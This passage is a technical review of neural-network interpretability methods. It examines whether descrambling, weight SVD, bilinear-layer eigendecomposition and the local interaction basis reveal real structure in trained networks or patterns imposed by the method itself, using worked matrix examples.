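Their other observation about this layer, that fast oscillations map to short distances, also needs to be restated in terms of the criterion. A fast oscillation along the hidden layer is a component that the criterion ranked as weak, so the picture shows that weaker components contribute to shorter distances. This agrees with the physics only if weaker components also carry faster oscillations in time, which depends on the first layer.

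### The polynomials on the output side

The Chebyshev-like curves are more likely to come from the network, because T does not act on the output side of W₂. Sule and colleagues found similar curves more directly, by computing the principal components of the second layer's preactivations, W₂ tanh(W₁X), and plotting the five strongest. Odd-numbered components tended to look like odd functions and even-numbered ones like even functions, as in a family of orthogonal polynomials. The curves also oscillated out of phase with one another, which Sule and colleagues consider more typical of polynomials than of sinusoids.

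To test for Chebyshev polynomials in particular, they shifted and rescaled the components and took their inner products with the first 20 polynomials. The large values formed an approximate band along the diagonal, so each component seems to be a mixture of a few polynomials of similar order. This is weaker evidence than a match with single polynomials would be, because many families of curves that gain one wiggle at each step would probably produce such a band.

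The components also can't be exact Chebyshev polynomials. Principal components are always orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two sums to zero over the grid. The Chebyshev polynomials 1 and 2x² − 1 aren't orthogonal on an evenly spaced grid, since the integral of their product from −1 to 1 is −2/3. Legendre polynomials, which begin 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2, are orthogonal in the limit of a fine grid, so they would be a natural alternative to compare.

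Even a good match would not show whether the polynomials come from the network's method or from its training examples, because many collections of smooth random curves have successive principal components with more and more wiggles. To check, researchers could reverse the final logsig function on the simulated distance distributions and compute their principal components without using the network. If the same polynomials appear, they describe the training set, and the network has learned to reproduce them.

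### What the hidden frequencies of layer one mean

The Fourier picture of DEERNet's first layer has input frequency on one axis and output frequency on the other. Because an exact minimiser sorts the principal components by strength, it puts components 2k and 2k + 1 on the waves with k cycles. Output frequency is therefore half a component's rank, rounded down.

This explains one of the filters in the picture, which Sule and colleagues describe as a band-pass filter along the output dimension, with most of the weights between −10 and 10 cycles. Such a band appears whenever a few strong components hold most of the weights, whatever those components do to a signal. Sule and colleagues found that the relative norm of the weights outside the band was 0.79 before descrambling and 0.0097 after descrambling with an eigensolver. Their three gradient searches left between 0.054 and 0.076. Exact minimisers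 should all leave the same amount, so these searches had probably not finished.

The low-pass filter that Amey and colleagues report concerns input frequencies instead, so the criterion cannot have produced it.

If output frequency is proportional to the cube root of input frequency, then a component's input frequency grows with the cube of its rank, so component 16 should oscillate about eight times as fast as component 8. We can test this without T by computing Wᵀu for each principal component u, finding its main frequency, and plotting that frequency against u's rank. A cubic curve would be a regularity in the weights and data, but it would not show that the layer "takes a cube root", because that phrase treats rank as if it were a physical frequency.

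### A plain filter can appear to rearrange frequencies

A circular convolution with a stride of one is a plain filter, so a sound method should not report that the convolution rearranges frequencies.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Sule and colleagues conclude that descrambling such a layer with white inputs changes nothing. This conclusion holds only if the gain falls steadily with frequency. They also assume a symmetric filter in their proof, which is unnecessary because WWᵀ is symmetric for any filter and has the same waves as eigenvectors.

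The 2024 version allows the gains to come in any order and concludes that the descrambler is a permutation of the neurons. If Π is the permutation that sorts the waves by gain, the proof arrives at

P = T(TΠ)ᵀ = TΠᵀTᵀ

and simplifies this to Πᵀ because TTᵀ = I. But Πᵀ stands between T and Tᵀ, so they do not cancel. The product converts a signal to waves, permutes the waves and converts it back. It reorders frequencies, which usually means mixing many neurons.

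A two-neuron example shows the difference between TΠᵀTᵀ and Πᵀ. Let T have columns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and let Π exchange them. Then TΠᵀTᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so it flips the sign of one neuron, whereas Πᵀ swaps the two neurons. For the earlier high-pass filter with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the sign flip lowers the smoothness criterion from its maximum of 8 to its minimum of 2, while the swap leaves it at 8.

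Now consider five neurons in a loop and a filter that partly blocks constant signals. Its gain is 1 for the flat wave, 3 for the two waves with one cycle and 2 for the two waves with two cycles. Descrambling with white inputs sorts these components by gain:

| Input wave | Gain | Output wave in the original order | Output wave after descrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle, first of the pair | 3 | One cycle | Flat |
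| One cycle, second of the pair | 3 | One cycle | One cycle |
| Two cycles, first of the pair | 2 | Two cycles | One cycle |
| Two cycles, second of the pair | 2 | Two cycles | Two cycles |
| Flat | 1 | Flat | Two cycles |

If the roughness values are 0, 1, 1, 16 and 16, descrambling lowers the criterion from 146 to 93. The layer is an ordinary filter in the original neuron order, but a reader of the descrambled weights would see a complicated frequency conversion in which a constant input appears to come out as the fastest wave.

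DEERNet's first layer is also supposed to respond weakly to constant signals and strongly to a band of higher frequencies. Sorting by strength could therefore rearrange the layer's frequencies even if a plain filter with scrambled neurons would explain the layer equally well. Researchers could run the replica's notch and low-pass filters through the same descrambling procedure, using DEER signals, to see whether a cubic curve appears. If it does, the curve is not evidence for a third operation.

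### Descrambling with pure noise

Noise contains no distances, baselines or physics, so if a pattern still appears when P is chosen using noise instead of DEER signals, it can't come from regularities in those signals. When Sule and colleagues descrambled DEERNet's first layer with noise, the band-pass pattern reappeared but the notch did not.

The return of an output band is expected. With white noise, the descrambler orders components by gain alone, so the largest weights must go to the lowest output frequencies. No other orthogonal matrix puts less weight outside the band.

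The missing notch is harder to interpret, because changing P cannot alter the layer's total response to a constant input. If the notch in the picture depends on the data, the picture must show something besides this response.

One possible explanation is that the data change which component becomes the flat wave. Suppose a layer has a gain of 1 for the baseline and 4 for an oscillation, and that in real signals the baseline is ten times as large as the oscillation. The preactivations then have sizes 10 and 4, so descrambling with real signals turns the baseline into the flat wave. The weights at zero output frequency are small, which leaves a gap in the middle of the picture. With noise, both inputs are equally large, so the oscillation becomes the flat wave. Its weights are four times as large as the baseline's, so the gap closes even though the layer's gain for the baseline is still 1.

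If this is what happened in DEERNet, the notch filter is real but the gap in the picture is an unreliable sign of it. Measuring the raw layer's response to a wave of each frequency would show whether the layer has such a filter, without using any noise or signal data.

### Comparing the weights with the physics

Sule and colleagues also looked for a model of the first layer that involves no descrambler. Let K be the DEER kernel written as a matrix, with one column for the signal of each distance. If z is a distance distribution, the network's input is x = Kz plus noise. Treating the distributions as if they were white, the inputs have the autocorrelation matrix

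E[xxᵀ] = KKᵀ + σ²I,

whose eigenvectors are the output directions of K. The linear theory of training predicts that the first layer's input directions will match them.

They compared the two by taking the two-dimensional Fourier transforms of the kernel's output directions and the layer's input directions, with each direction scaled by its gain. Both transforms contained streaks along cubic curves, though the network's was noisier. The comparison doesn't use T, so the smoothness criterion cannot have produced the resemblance. In the 2023 version, they also replaced the cubic kernel with a quartic one, and the notch became narrower. T doesn't depend on the kernel, so this change must also come from the physics, through the weights or the data.

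These are the best reasons to think that the reading of layer one reflects more than the method. Sule and colleagues conclude that the layer acts as a pseudoinverse, but these reasons support a narrower claim. A pseudoinverse shares the kernel's directions but has the reciprocals of its gains. If the kernel K has gains of 4 and 1, its pseudoinverse has gains of ¼ and 1, so the direction K amplifies most becomes the weakest. A layer whose strongest directions match those of K is closer to the transpose of K, which measures how well the input matches each typical signal. The later layer could still complete the inversion.

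The comparison also can't confirm that the notch removes the baseline, because K describes only the signals of electron pairs, not the baseline. Real distance distributions are also far from white, because they are positive and smooth.

### Networks trained on decay curves

Sule and colleagues also examined the input directions of their networks, which estimate two decay times from a noisy curve. They sampled each curve at 64 moments between 0 and 800, with decay times from 50 to 500 in the same units. Each network received 128 numbers: one kind received the noisy curve twice, and the other received the noisy curve followed by a smooth version. To make the smooth version, they fitted the decay times with regularised least squares and redrew the curve without noise.

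They then plotted the first three input directions of each first layer at signal-to-noise ratios of 1, 30 and 100. Sums of two exponentials fitted many of these directions well. In networks that had received the noisy curve twice, the two halves of each direction were nearly identical. In the others, each direction had a break between the 64th and 65th entries, and each half followed its own curve. The fits were worse in noisy conditions, especially for the networks without a smooth copy.

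The fitted curves sometimes had negative coefficients, although every training signal had positive ones. Sule and colleagues infer that the first layer learns the general signal model rather than the examples. They also suggest that the second kind of network generalises better because its two halves give it a more varied library of signals.

Much of this has a simpler explanation. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes every row of W₁ by some positive or negative multiple of the input x. After training, each row is its random starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs, so we should expect input directions that resemble the inputs. If every input has two identical halves, so does every such sum. Sums of many decay curves aren't exactly sums of two exponentials, but the two-exponential fit is flexible enough to follow many smooth curves closely.

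The input directions therefore show which signals the layer responds to. They reveal less about what the layer does with those signals, because much of the directions' shape comes from the training data.

The data used for descrambling mattered here as well. With signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, descrambling one of these layers revealed no clear pattern, either in the Fourier picture or in the singular vectors. Descrambling the same weights with noise alone gave a much more readable result. Noise gave the simpler picture because TΣVᵀ pairs each input direction with one wave, while real signals mix the directions.

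### Asking for a diagonal matrix instead

The diagonal sum, which Amey and colleagues propose for networks that work on spectra, gives a different picture. Its best P is VUᵀ, so for a square W the descrambled weights are

PW = VUᵀUΣVᵀ = VΣVᵀ.

To compare this with smoothness, take the layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, and give it white inputs:

| Criterion | Best P | Rows of PW | Smoothness criterion | Diagonal sum |
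|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Rotation by 45° | (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71) | 2 | 2.12 |
| Diagonal sum | Identity | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 | 3 |

The diagonal answer suggests that the layer keeps its inputs separate and amplifies one of them, while the smooth answer suggests that it converts them into two waves, one flat and one alternating. Both matrices are exact rewritings of the same weights. They have the same WᵀW, and therefore the same gains of 2 and 1, but the description in terms of waves or separate channels comes from the criterion. Maximising the sum of the squared diagonal entries also gives the identity here.

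The diagonal sum also creates an artefact, making every square layer appear to stretch its input along certain directions without turning it, because VΣVᵀ is always symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. For example, the Fourier transform for two samples has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). This matrix is orthogonal, so the best P is its inverse and PW is the identity matrix. A reader would conclude that the layer does nothing. The criterion is based on the assumption that each output should resemble the matching input, and applying it removes evidence against that assumption. It also does not depend on the data, since Tr(PW) contains no signals.

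### How surprising is half the norm on the diagonal?

In the speech network, the squared-diagonal criterion put about half of the first weight matrix's norm on the main diagonal. Amey and colleagues read these entries as a soft low-pass filter. The network's input is 1,032 numbers, made up of a spectrum of 129 frequencies at each of eight successive moments.

A comparison with arbitrary matrices helps to judge that number. For a square layer with n neurons, the solution P = VUᵀ gives diagonal entries that add up to σ₁ + … + σₙ. The squares of n numbers with a fixed sum are smallest when the numbers are equal. The diagonal therefore holds at least this share of the squared norm:

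(σ₁ + … + σₙ)² / n(σ₁² + … + σₙ²).

If half of the gains are equal and the rest are zero, the diagonal holds at least 50 per cent of the norm, whatever the layer does. For a large square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, it holds about 72 per cent. The guaranteed share is smaller for a layer with fewer neurons than inputs, because the diagonal then crosses only some of the columns. Even so, finding half of the norm on the diagonal is not by itself evidence of a filter.

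The weights on the diagonals of the other seven moments may be more informative, because the criterion does not reward weights there. In a random matrix, the remaining weights would be scattered instead of forming lines, so these lines are better evidence that the layer combines the same frequency from different moments.

Some of the evidence was visible before descrambling. Amey and colleagues found a faint repetition every 129 entries along the rows of the raw matrix, and averaging the eight blocks revealed a pattern of accepted and rejected frequencies. They chose the diagonal criterion after seeing these results. If the rows are not rescaled separately, the repetition averaged over all rows depends only on WᵀW, so no orthogonal P could create or destroy it.

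### What the permitted matrices add

The set of permitted matrices P also affects the explanation. Amey and colleagues call this set the descrambler group, because making two permitted changes in a row, or undoing one, must give another permitted change. A larger group makes it easier to find a striking pattern, but also easier to create one through the choice of P.

| Permitted P | What stays the same for every P | What the method can add |
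|---|---|---|
| Permutations | The weights of each neuron | An order |
| Orthogonal matrices | The gains and input directions | A pattern across the hidden layer |
| All invertible matrices | The set of inputs that the layer ignores | New gains and nearly any pattern |

With permutations, every row of PW is the weight vector of an actual neuron, and the rewritten network computes exactly the same function. But finding the best order is hard. If the criterion sums squared differences between neighbours around the loop, the search is a travelling-salesman problem with neurons as cities. Many layers will also have no smooth order. A layer with only a few very different neurons looks jagged in any order, whereas a rotation can still turn its strongest component into a flat wave.

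Allowing all invertible matrices causes the opposite problem, even if P must preserve volume. For two neurons, P can multiply the flat part of each signal by 1,000 and divide the rough part by 1,000. Its determinant is 1, but the smoothness criterion falls by a factor of a million. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number would lower the criterion further, so there is no best P.

We could instead allow any P that makes the outgoing signals white, so that PSSᵀPᵀ = I. But then the criterion is

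‖DPS‖² = Tr(DᵀDPSSᵀPᵀ) = Tr(DᵀD),

which is the same for every permitted P. The method would have no basis to prefer. Smoothness can select among orthogonal matrices only because they preserve the differences in strength between components, and those differences decide the order of the waves.

Comparing two groups of transformations on one layer would show how much the larger group contributes. For DEERNet, researchers could search for the smoothest order of the 80 neurons, allowing sign flips. If the interlocking waves are visible after reordering alone, they are patterns in the neurons' own weights. If they appear only after a rotation, researchers should try the same rotation procedure on random weights with the same gains before interpreting the waves.

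## Do different eigendecompositions of the same network agree?

The gradient search and the formula P = TUᵀ should agree because both start from the same matrix, SSᵀ. Several other methods for interpreting networks also use an eigendecomposition but apply it to other matrices, so two of these methods can give different directions for the same trained layer even if both calculations are exact.

In the table, x is the input to a layer with weights W. The Jacobian J is a matrix of slopes that measure how much each feature of the next layer changes for a small change in each input.

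| Method | Matrix whose eigenvectors it uses | What the matrix depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the inputs | E[xxᵀ] | Data |
| Principal components of the preactivations | W E[xxᵀ] Wᵀ | Data and weights |
| SVD of the weights | WᵀW and WWᵀ | Weights |
| Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer | Q, which describes how pairs of inputs combine in one output | Weights and a chosen output |
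| Local interaction basis | The average of JᵀJ, with rescaled inputs | Data, weights and the next layer's basis |

### Singular vectors of the weights

The simplest option is to take the SVD of the weights alone, without using any data. In 2022, Davis Brown and others did this for convolutional networks trained on photographs. They measured how strongly each image activated each singular direction, then studied the directions the way researchers study neurons, for instance by collecting example images. Some directions were easier to interpret than neurons. The direction with the largest gain was consistently harder to interpret, and in one network it tended to respond to a fur-like texture that many classes share.

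A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, which researchers have to flatten into a matrix before taking the SVD. Different ways of flattening it generally give different singular vectors.

Also in 2022, other researchers applied the SVD to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose layers all read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns this list into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The researchers multiplied the singular vectors of individual layers by the same matrix and looked at the highest-scoring words. In one late layer, a direction gave high scores to words about fire, and its negative gave high scores to words about ice. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) recount in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* that the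 high-scoring words for such directions often form recognisable groups, and that researchers can edit the network by changing the directions.

The unembedding matrix already relates the coordinates of the residual stream to words, so this method doesn't need a criterion such as smoothness. But someone still has to judge whether a list of words has a common theme. The GPT-2 researchers used another language model for this task, and it identified a theme in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the leading directions of the fully connected layers. They warned that it tended to find meanings too readily.

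As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with random matrices, and the groups disappeared. The groups therefore come from training, but this control doesn't show that the singular vectors are better than other directions in the same layer. A stricter control would apply a random rotation to the leading singular vectors and compare the resulting word lists with the originals. If the new lists were equally easy to read, the layer would write to a meaningful subspace, but the singular vectors would not be special directions within it.

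Manvi and Tajreen tested whether a direction's word list predicts what the direction does. In Gemma-2-2B, a small 26-layer language model from Google, they added a direction to the residual stream, measured how the scores of all words changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and the scores from the unembedding matrix. For fully connected layers, the correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in the late layers, and 0.91 in the last. A high correlation is expected in the last layer, since only a normalisation step separates it from the unembedding matrix. In the early layers, the word lists were almost useless as predictions because later layers transform the early layers' output.

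To find the directions used in this test, Manvi and Tajreen used a variant of the SVD. They cut each weight matrix into blocks of columns, typically 512 wide, and took the SVD of each block. They scored a direction by the share of the layer's output that lay along it, minus the share for a random direction. In the fully connected part of layer 12, directions from the blocks scored 12.2 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for directions from the whole matrix. They conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises its local structure poorly.

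The scores do not establish this, because they appear to be averages over directions. This layer has 36 directions with the default settings. Singular vectors of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so together they can't hold more than 100 per cent of the output, and their average can't exceed 2.8 per cent. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same part of the output can be counted many times. If the scores are averages, the 36 whole-matrix directions together hold about 54 per cent of the output, which is a good result for directions computed without data.

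The blocks also depend on the arbitrary order of the hidden neurons. Each column in this layer belongs to one hidden neuron, so reordering the neurons would put different ones in each block and change the directions. With the SVD of the whole matrix, reordering the columns only reorders the entries of the input directions.

Xue and Andrzejak return to decomposing the whole matrix in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026). They treat each pair of singular vectors in GPT-2's fully connected layers as a unit whose input direction detects a pattern and whose output direction determines what the layer adds in response. They report that their method finds the dominant units orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a second network. Like every exact change of basis, it also stays faithful to the original weights, so its faithfulness is not a reason to prefer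 singular vectors to another basis.

### Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

The SVD of a weight matrix leaves out the nonlinear function that follows it. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying a layer without one. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by each of two weight matrices, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. Many current language models use a similar layer that also applies a nonlinear function to one of the two results.

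If a and b are the two weight vectors of a neuron, its output is

(aᵀx)(bᵀx) = xᵀ(abᵀ)x.

An output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of its neurons. With weight uₖ for neuron k, it equals xᵀQx, where

Q = u₁a₁b₁ᵀ + u₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Since xᵀQx and xᵀQᵀx are the same number, we can replace Q with the average of Q and its transpose. The new Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1 and real eigenvalues λᵢ, and Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. Substituting this gives

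xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵀvᵢ)(vᵢᵀx) = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)².

The output is now a sum of separate contributions, one from each eigenvector, with no products between different eigenvectors. For example, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The neuron's weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each 45 degrees from both weight vectors. An eigenvector's contribution contains a square, so it is the same for a pattern and its negative.

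Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They computed a separate Q for each class and drew its eigenvectors as images. Of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit, only a few were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. Strong negative eigenvectors responded to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

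They also tested the method on a task with a known answer. The network had to decide whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Q had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector computed the required similarity. The task suits the method because a quadratic layer naturally responds to both a pattern and its negative, but the result shows the method can recover a known computation from the weights.

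Researchers tested whether the eigenvectors affected the network's answers by using them to construct patterns that should cause the network to classify images as a chosen digit when added to them. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than randomly rearranged versions did. In a network trained without added noise, the eigenvectors had revealed overfitting to rarely used pixels at the edge of the image, and the researchers could also build such a pattern from those pixels.

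### Do the eigenvectors survive retraining?

The method lets us compare networks from different training starts unusually directly, because we can draw each eigenvector in pixels, which have a fixed order, without first aligning a hidden layer. Across five training runs, the strongest eigenvectors for the same digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, or an angle of about 37 to 26 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The agreement generally increased with the size of the network, and networks of different sizes had similar leading eigenvectors. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent.

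The training method affected the eigenvectors more than the initial weights did. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels. Adding random noise to the images during training made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Shifting the images by up to seven pixels produced several copies of the same detector in different places. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed many small eigenvalues but hardly changed the leading eigenvectors. The paper's main text reports that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show an increase.

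The explanation also depends on which outputs are decomposed. Besides decomposing one Q per digit, Pearce and colleagues applied an SVD to all the outputs together. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a horizontal line, especially 5. The first decomposition would lead a reader to describe how the layer recognises a 5, and the second how it separates vertical from horizontal strokes. Both decompositions are exact if they include every term, but readers look only at the largest ones.

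### Bilinear layers in language models

Computing Q for a language model requires first finding meaningful outputs. To find them, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to express a model's internal signals as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they chose an output direction that becomes active after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely.

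The Q for this direction had two eigenvalues that stood out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. An input associated with negative words activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. If a negation is also present, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue becomes much more active and the output rises. The activation computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output's full activation, or 0.76 when the output was active. Pearce and colleagues say they selected this example by hand.

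They also tested many output directions in three models with up to 335 million parameters. When an output was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most outputs. The eigendecomposition is exact for any output, but whether two eigenvectors are enough depends on how the dictionary, a separately trained sparse autoencoder, was made. Training a sparse autoencoder 16 times longer barely changed its reconstruction error, from 0.17 to 0.15, but raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59.

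The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, which Pearce and colleagues expect to limit interpretation when many eigenvalues are large. The method takes its features directly from the weights, without requiring each feature to activate rarely or be specific. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, notes that the activations of such features are not necessarily sparse.

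### The local interaction basis

The methods so far examine a layer by itself. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, also take into account what the next layer does with each direction. Their aim is a basis in which every direction matters to the rest of the network and each feature interacts with only a few features in the next layer. They compute it in four steps:

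1. Subtract the average from the layer's signals and rotate them to their principal components. Drop directions with almost no variation, and rescale the others so that each has a variance of 1. This rescaling is called whitening.
2. For every input in the dataset, compute the Jacobian J, using the whitened directions of this layer and the features already chosen for the next.
3. Average JᵀJ over the dataset and rotate to its eigenvectors. Drop directions that have almost no effect on the next layer.
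4. Multiply each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that features with more influence are larger.

The procedure starts at the last layer, where it uses ordinary principal components, and works backwards. If U holds the principal components of a layer's centred signals x, Θ their sizes, R the eigenvectors from step 3 and Λ the square roots of the eigenvalues, the new features are

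ΛRᵀΘ⁻¹Uᵀx.

This is not a rotation, because Θ⁻¹ and Λ stretch the signals, but the data and the Jacobians fix the amount of stretching.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this basis with principal components on three kinds of task. They first trained five small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks usually solve the problem with waves of a few frequencies, so a good basis should separate the frequencies.

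In the middle of the networks, 14 principal components seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three directions in the interaction basis. But the interaction basis did not generally separate frequencies better than principal components did. It had the same number of nearly pure features or slightly fewer in four of the five networks, and many more in the fifth, 13 against 5. It needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the fully connected layer in only three.

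The results were clearer for five small networks that classify photographs. The interaction basis needed fewer connections between every pair of layers, and 25 connections per pair were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction, whereas principal components spread it over several. That single direction ranked a random animal above a random vehicle 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the whole network.

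The animal–vehicle label explained only 54 per cent of the variation along that direction. To check whether the remaining variation mattered, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's value with the average for its correct label, and accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Part of the increase must come from giving the network the correct label, but the result shows that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

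The method did not help with language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, and position explained about 97 per cent of their variation. Most other directions had no clear meaning, and principal components gave very similar results. In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions between features before the model's loss rose by 0.1. The new basis usually did slightly better in the fully connected layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues considered the remaining interactions too dense to interpret.

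They did not test the method against sparse autoencoders, but they had the impression that the autoencoders' features were easier to understand. They suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. If so, this method cannot give every feature its own direction, and neither can principal components or singular vectors, because all three provide at most one direction per dimension. The bilinear method is less restricted because every output has its own set of eigenvectors.

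Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version of their basis, which uses the Jacobian to the final layer instead of the next one. They give figures for an addition network, where the global version needed 131 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the fully connected layer, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version. The two versions used different matrices but produced very similar features.

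### When the bases coincide

A linear layer with two inputs shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second, so that E[xxᵀ] has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that WᵀW has rows (16, 9) and (9, 16), and that the next layer is the last.

The strongest principal component of the inputs is (1, 0), and the strongest input direction of the weights is (1, 1). For the interaction basis, whitening halves the first input, so the average of JᵀJ has rows (64, 18) and (18, 16). Its eigenvectors are (3, 1) and (1, −3), with eigenvalues 70 and 10. In terms of the original inputs, the first eigenvector gives a feature proportional to 1.5x₁ + x₂.

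| Method | Strongest direction | Angle from the first input |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the inputs | (1, 0) | 0° |
| SVD of the weights | (1, 1) | 45° |
| Local interaction basis | (1.5, 1) | 34° |

Principal components follow the size of the inputs and the SVD follows the gains, whereas the interaction basis combines the two.

The first two methods can share a complete set of directions only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter:

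E[xxᵀ] · WᵀW = WᵀW · E[xxᵀ].

This is the general condition for two symmetric matrices to have the same perpendicular eigenvectors. White inputs always satisfy it. Whitening then doesn't change the directions, so the interaction basis consists of the input directions of W, which match the output directions that descrambling with noise uses. The principal components of the inputs are arbitrary in this case because the inputs vary equally in every direction.

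Even if two decompositions give the same directions, they can order them differently. In the earlier example of a large baseline and a smaller oscillation with a higher gain, principal components put the baseline first, and the SVD puts the oscillation first.

For a linear layer, the interaction basis and the principal components of the preactivations agree whatever the inputs are. Let C = E[xxᵀ] and write the SVD of WC^½ as UΛRᵀ. The preactivations then have the autocorrelation matrix

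WCWᵀ = UΛ²Uᵀ,

so U holds their principal components. In whitened coordinates, JᵀJ is RΛ²Rᵀ, and the features of the interaction basis are

ΛRᵀC^(−½)x = UᵀWx.

These are the preactivations measured along their own principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that some of the irrelevant principal components would disappear if one applied the method after a linear step instead of before it.

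The smoothness descrambler P = TUᵀ uses the same components. If we treat DEERNet's preactivations as the last layer and ignore their averages, the interaction basis would give UᵀW₁x, and descrambling gives TUᵀW₁x. Both methods would divide the layer into the same parts, but the interaction basis would list them separately, while descrambling would represent them as waves.

### What nonlinear layers change

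With a nonlinear function, the agreement no longer holds because J varies across inputs. Suppose a neuron's preactivation varies widely but always stays below zero, so its ReLU always outputs zero. Both PCA of the preactivations and SVD of the incoming weights may rank this neuron first. The interaction basis drops it because the slope from the preactivation to the next layer is always zero.

For a bilinear layer we can compare the interaction basis with the eigenvectors of Q directly. The slope of xᵀQx with respect to x is 2Qx, so the average of JᵀJ is 4Q E[xxᵀ] Q. With white inputs of unit strength, this becomes

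4Q² = Σᵢ 4λᵢ²vᵢvᵢᵀ.

Both methods then give the same directions for a single output if no two eigenvalues have the same absolute value. But squaring removes the sign of λᵢ. For the neuron that computes x₁x₂, the eigenvalues ½ and −½ both become 1 after squaring and multiplying by 4, so every direction in the plane of x₁ and x₂ is an eigenvector. The interaction basis could therefore return x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

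The negation example from Pearce and colleagues has a similar near-tie. Its eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66 have squares of 0.38 and 0.44, so a small sampling error could mix the two directions. Mixing them would hide the cancellation between a positive and a negative contribution that explains how the output works.

The methods also differ when a network has several outputs, because the interaction basis needs one set of directions for the whole layer, while Pearce and colleagues compute a separate set for each output. With white inputs, the interaction basis uses the eigenvectors of the sum of the squared Qs. These sets can all match only if the Qs share eigenvectors. In Pearce and colleagues' digit networks, the eigenvectors of different digits often overlapped without being identical.

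### How close trained networks come

Training could make the bases agree even if the data are not white. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training tends to align three matrices on each side of a layer. On the input side, these are E[xxᵀ], WᵀW and the autocorrelation matrix of the gradients, which measure how the network's error changes with each input. The output side has the corresponding matrices for the preactivations. If the matrices on one side are proportional, the principal components and singular vectors on that side have the same directions in the same order.

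Ziyin and colleagues explain the alignments as a balance between random variation in the gradients, which expands the signals and weights in some directions, and weight decay, which shrinks them in all directions. They prove that the matrices become proportional if training has settled at a local minimum and the relevant averages have stopped changing. When weight decay is weak, some of the alignments could take longer to appear than anyone would train a network.

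In ResNet18, an image network, Ziyin and colleagues found all the alignments to a significant degree in the last two fully connected layers. They expect later layers to align better than earlier ones because updates to the earlier layers continue to vary in many directions. They think the proportionality is highly unlikely to hold perfectly in every layer.

A weaker relation seems to be more common. In many of their experiments, at least one pair of matrices was well aligned on each side of the layer. This makes all the matrices on a side powers of one another within a shared subspace. For example, if E[xxᵀ] is proportional to WᵀW, the preactivations have an autocorrelation matrix proportional to

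W(WᵀW)Wᵀ = (WWᵀ)².

The principal components of the preactivations are then exactly the output directions of W, but their strengths differ. Gains of 3 and 2 give strengths in the ratio 81 to 16 instead of 9 to 4. Some possible relations have negative powers, which make the strongest direction of one matrix the weakest of the other. Different layers of the same network often follow different relations, so agreement in one layer doesn't guarantee agreement in the next.

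Ziyin and colleagues prove that under perfect alignment, when all six relations hold, each matrix is proportional to a projection, which keeps some directions unchanged and removes the others. The methods would then agree on which subspace the layer uses. But all directions in that subspace would have the same eigenvalue, so any perpendicular axes within it would be equally valid, and an eigendecomposition could not identify individual features.

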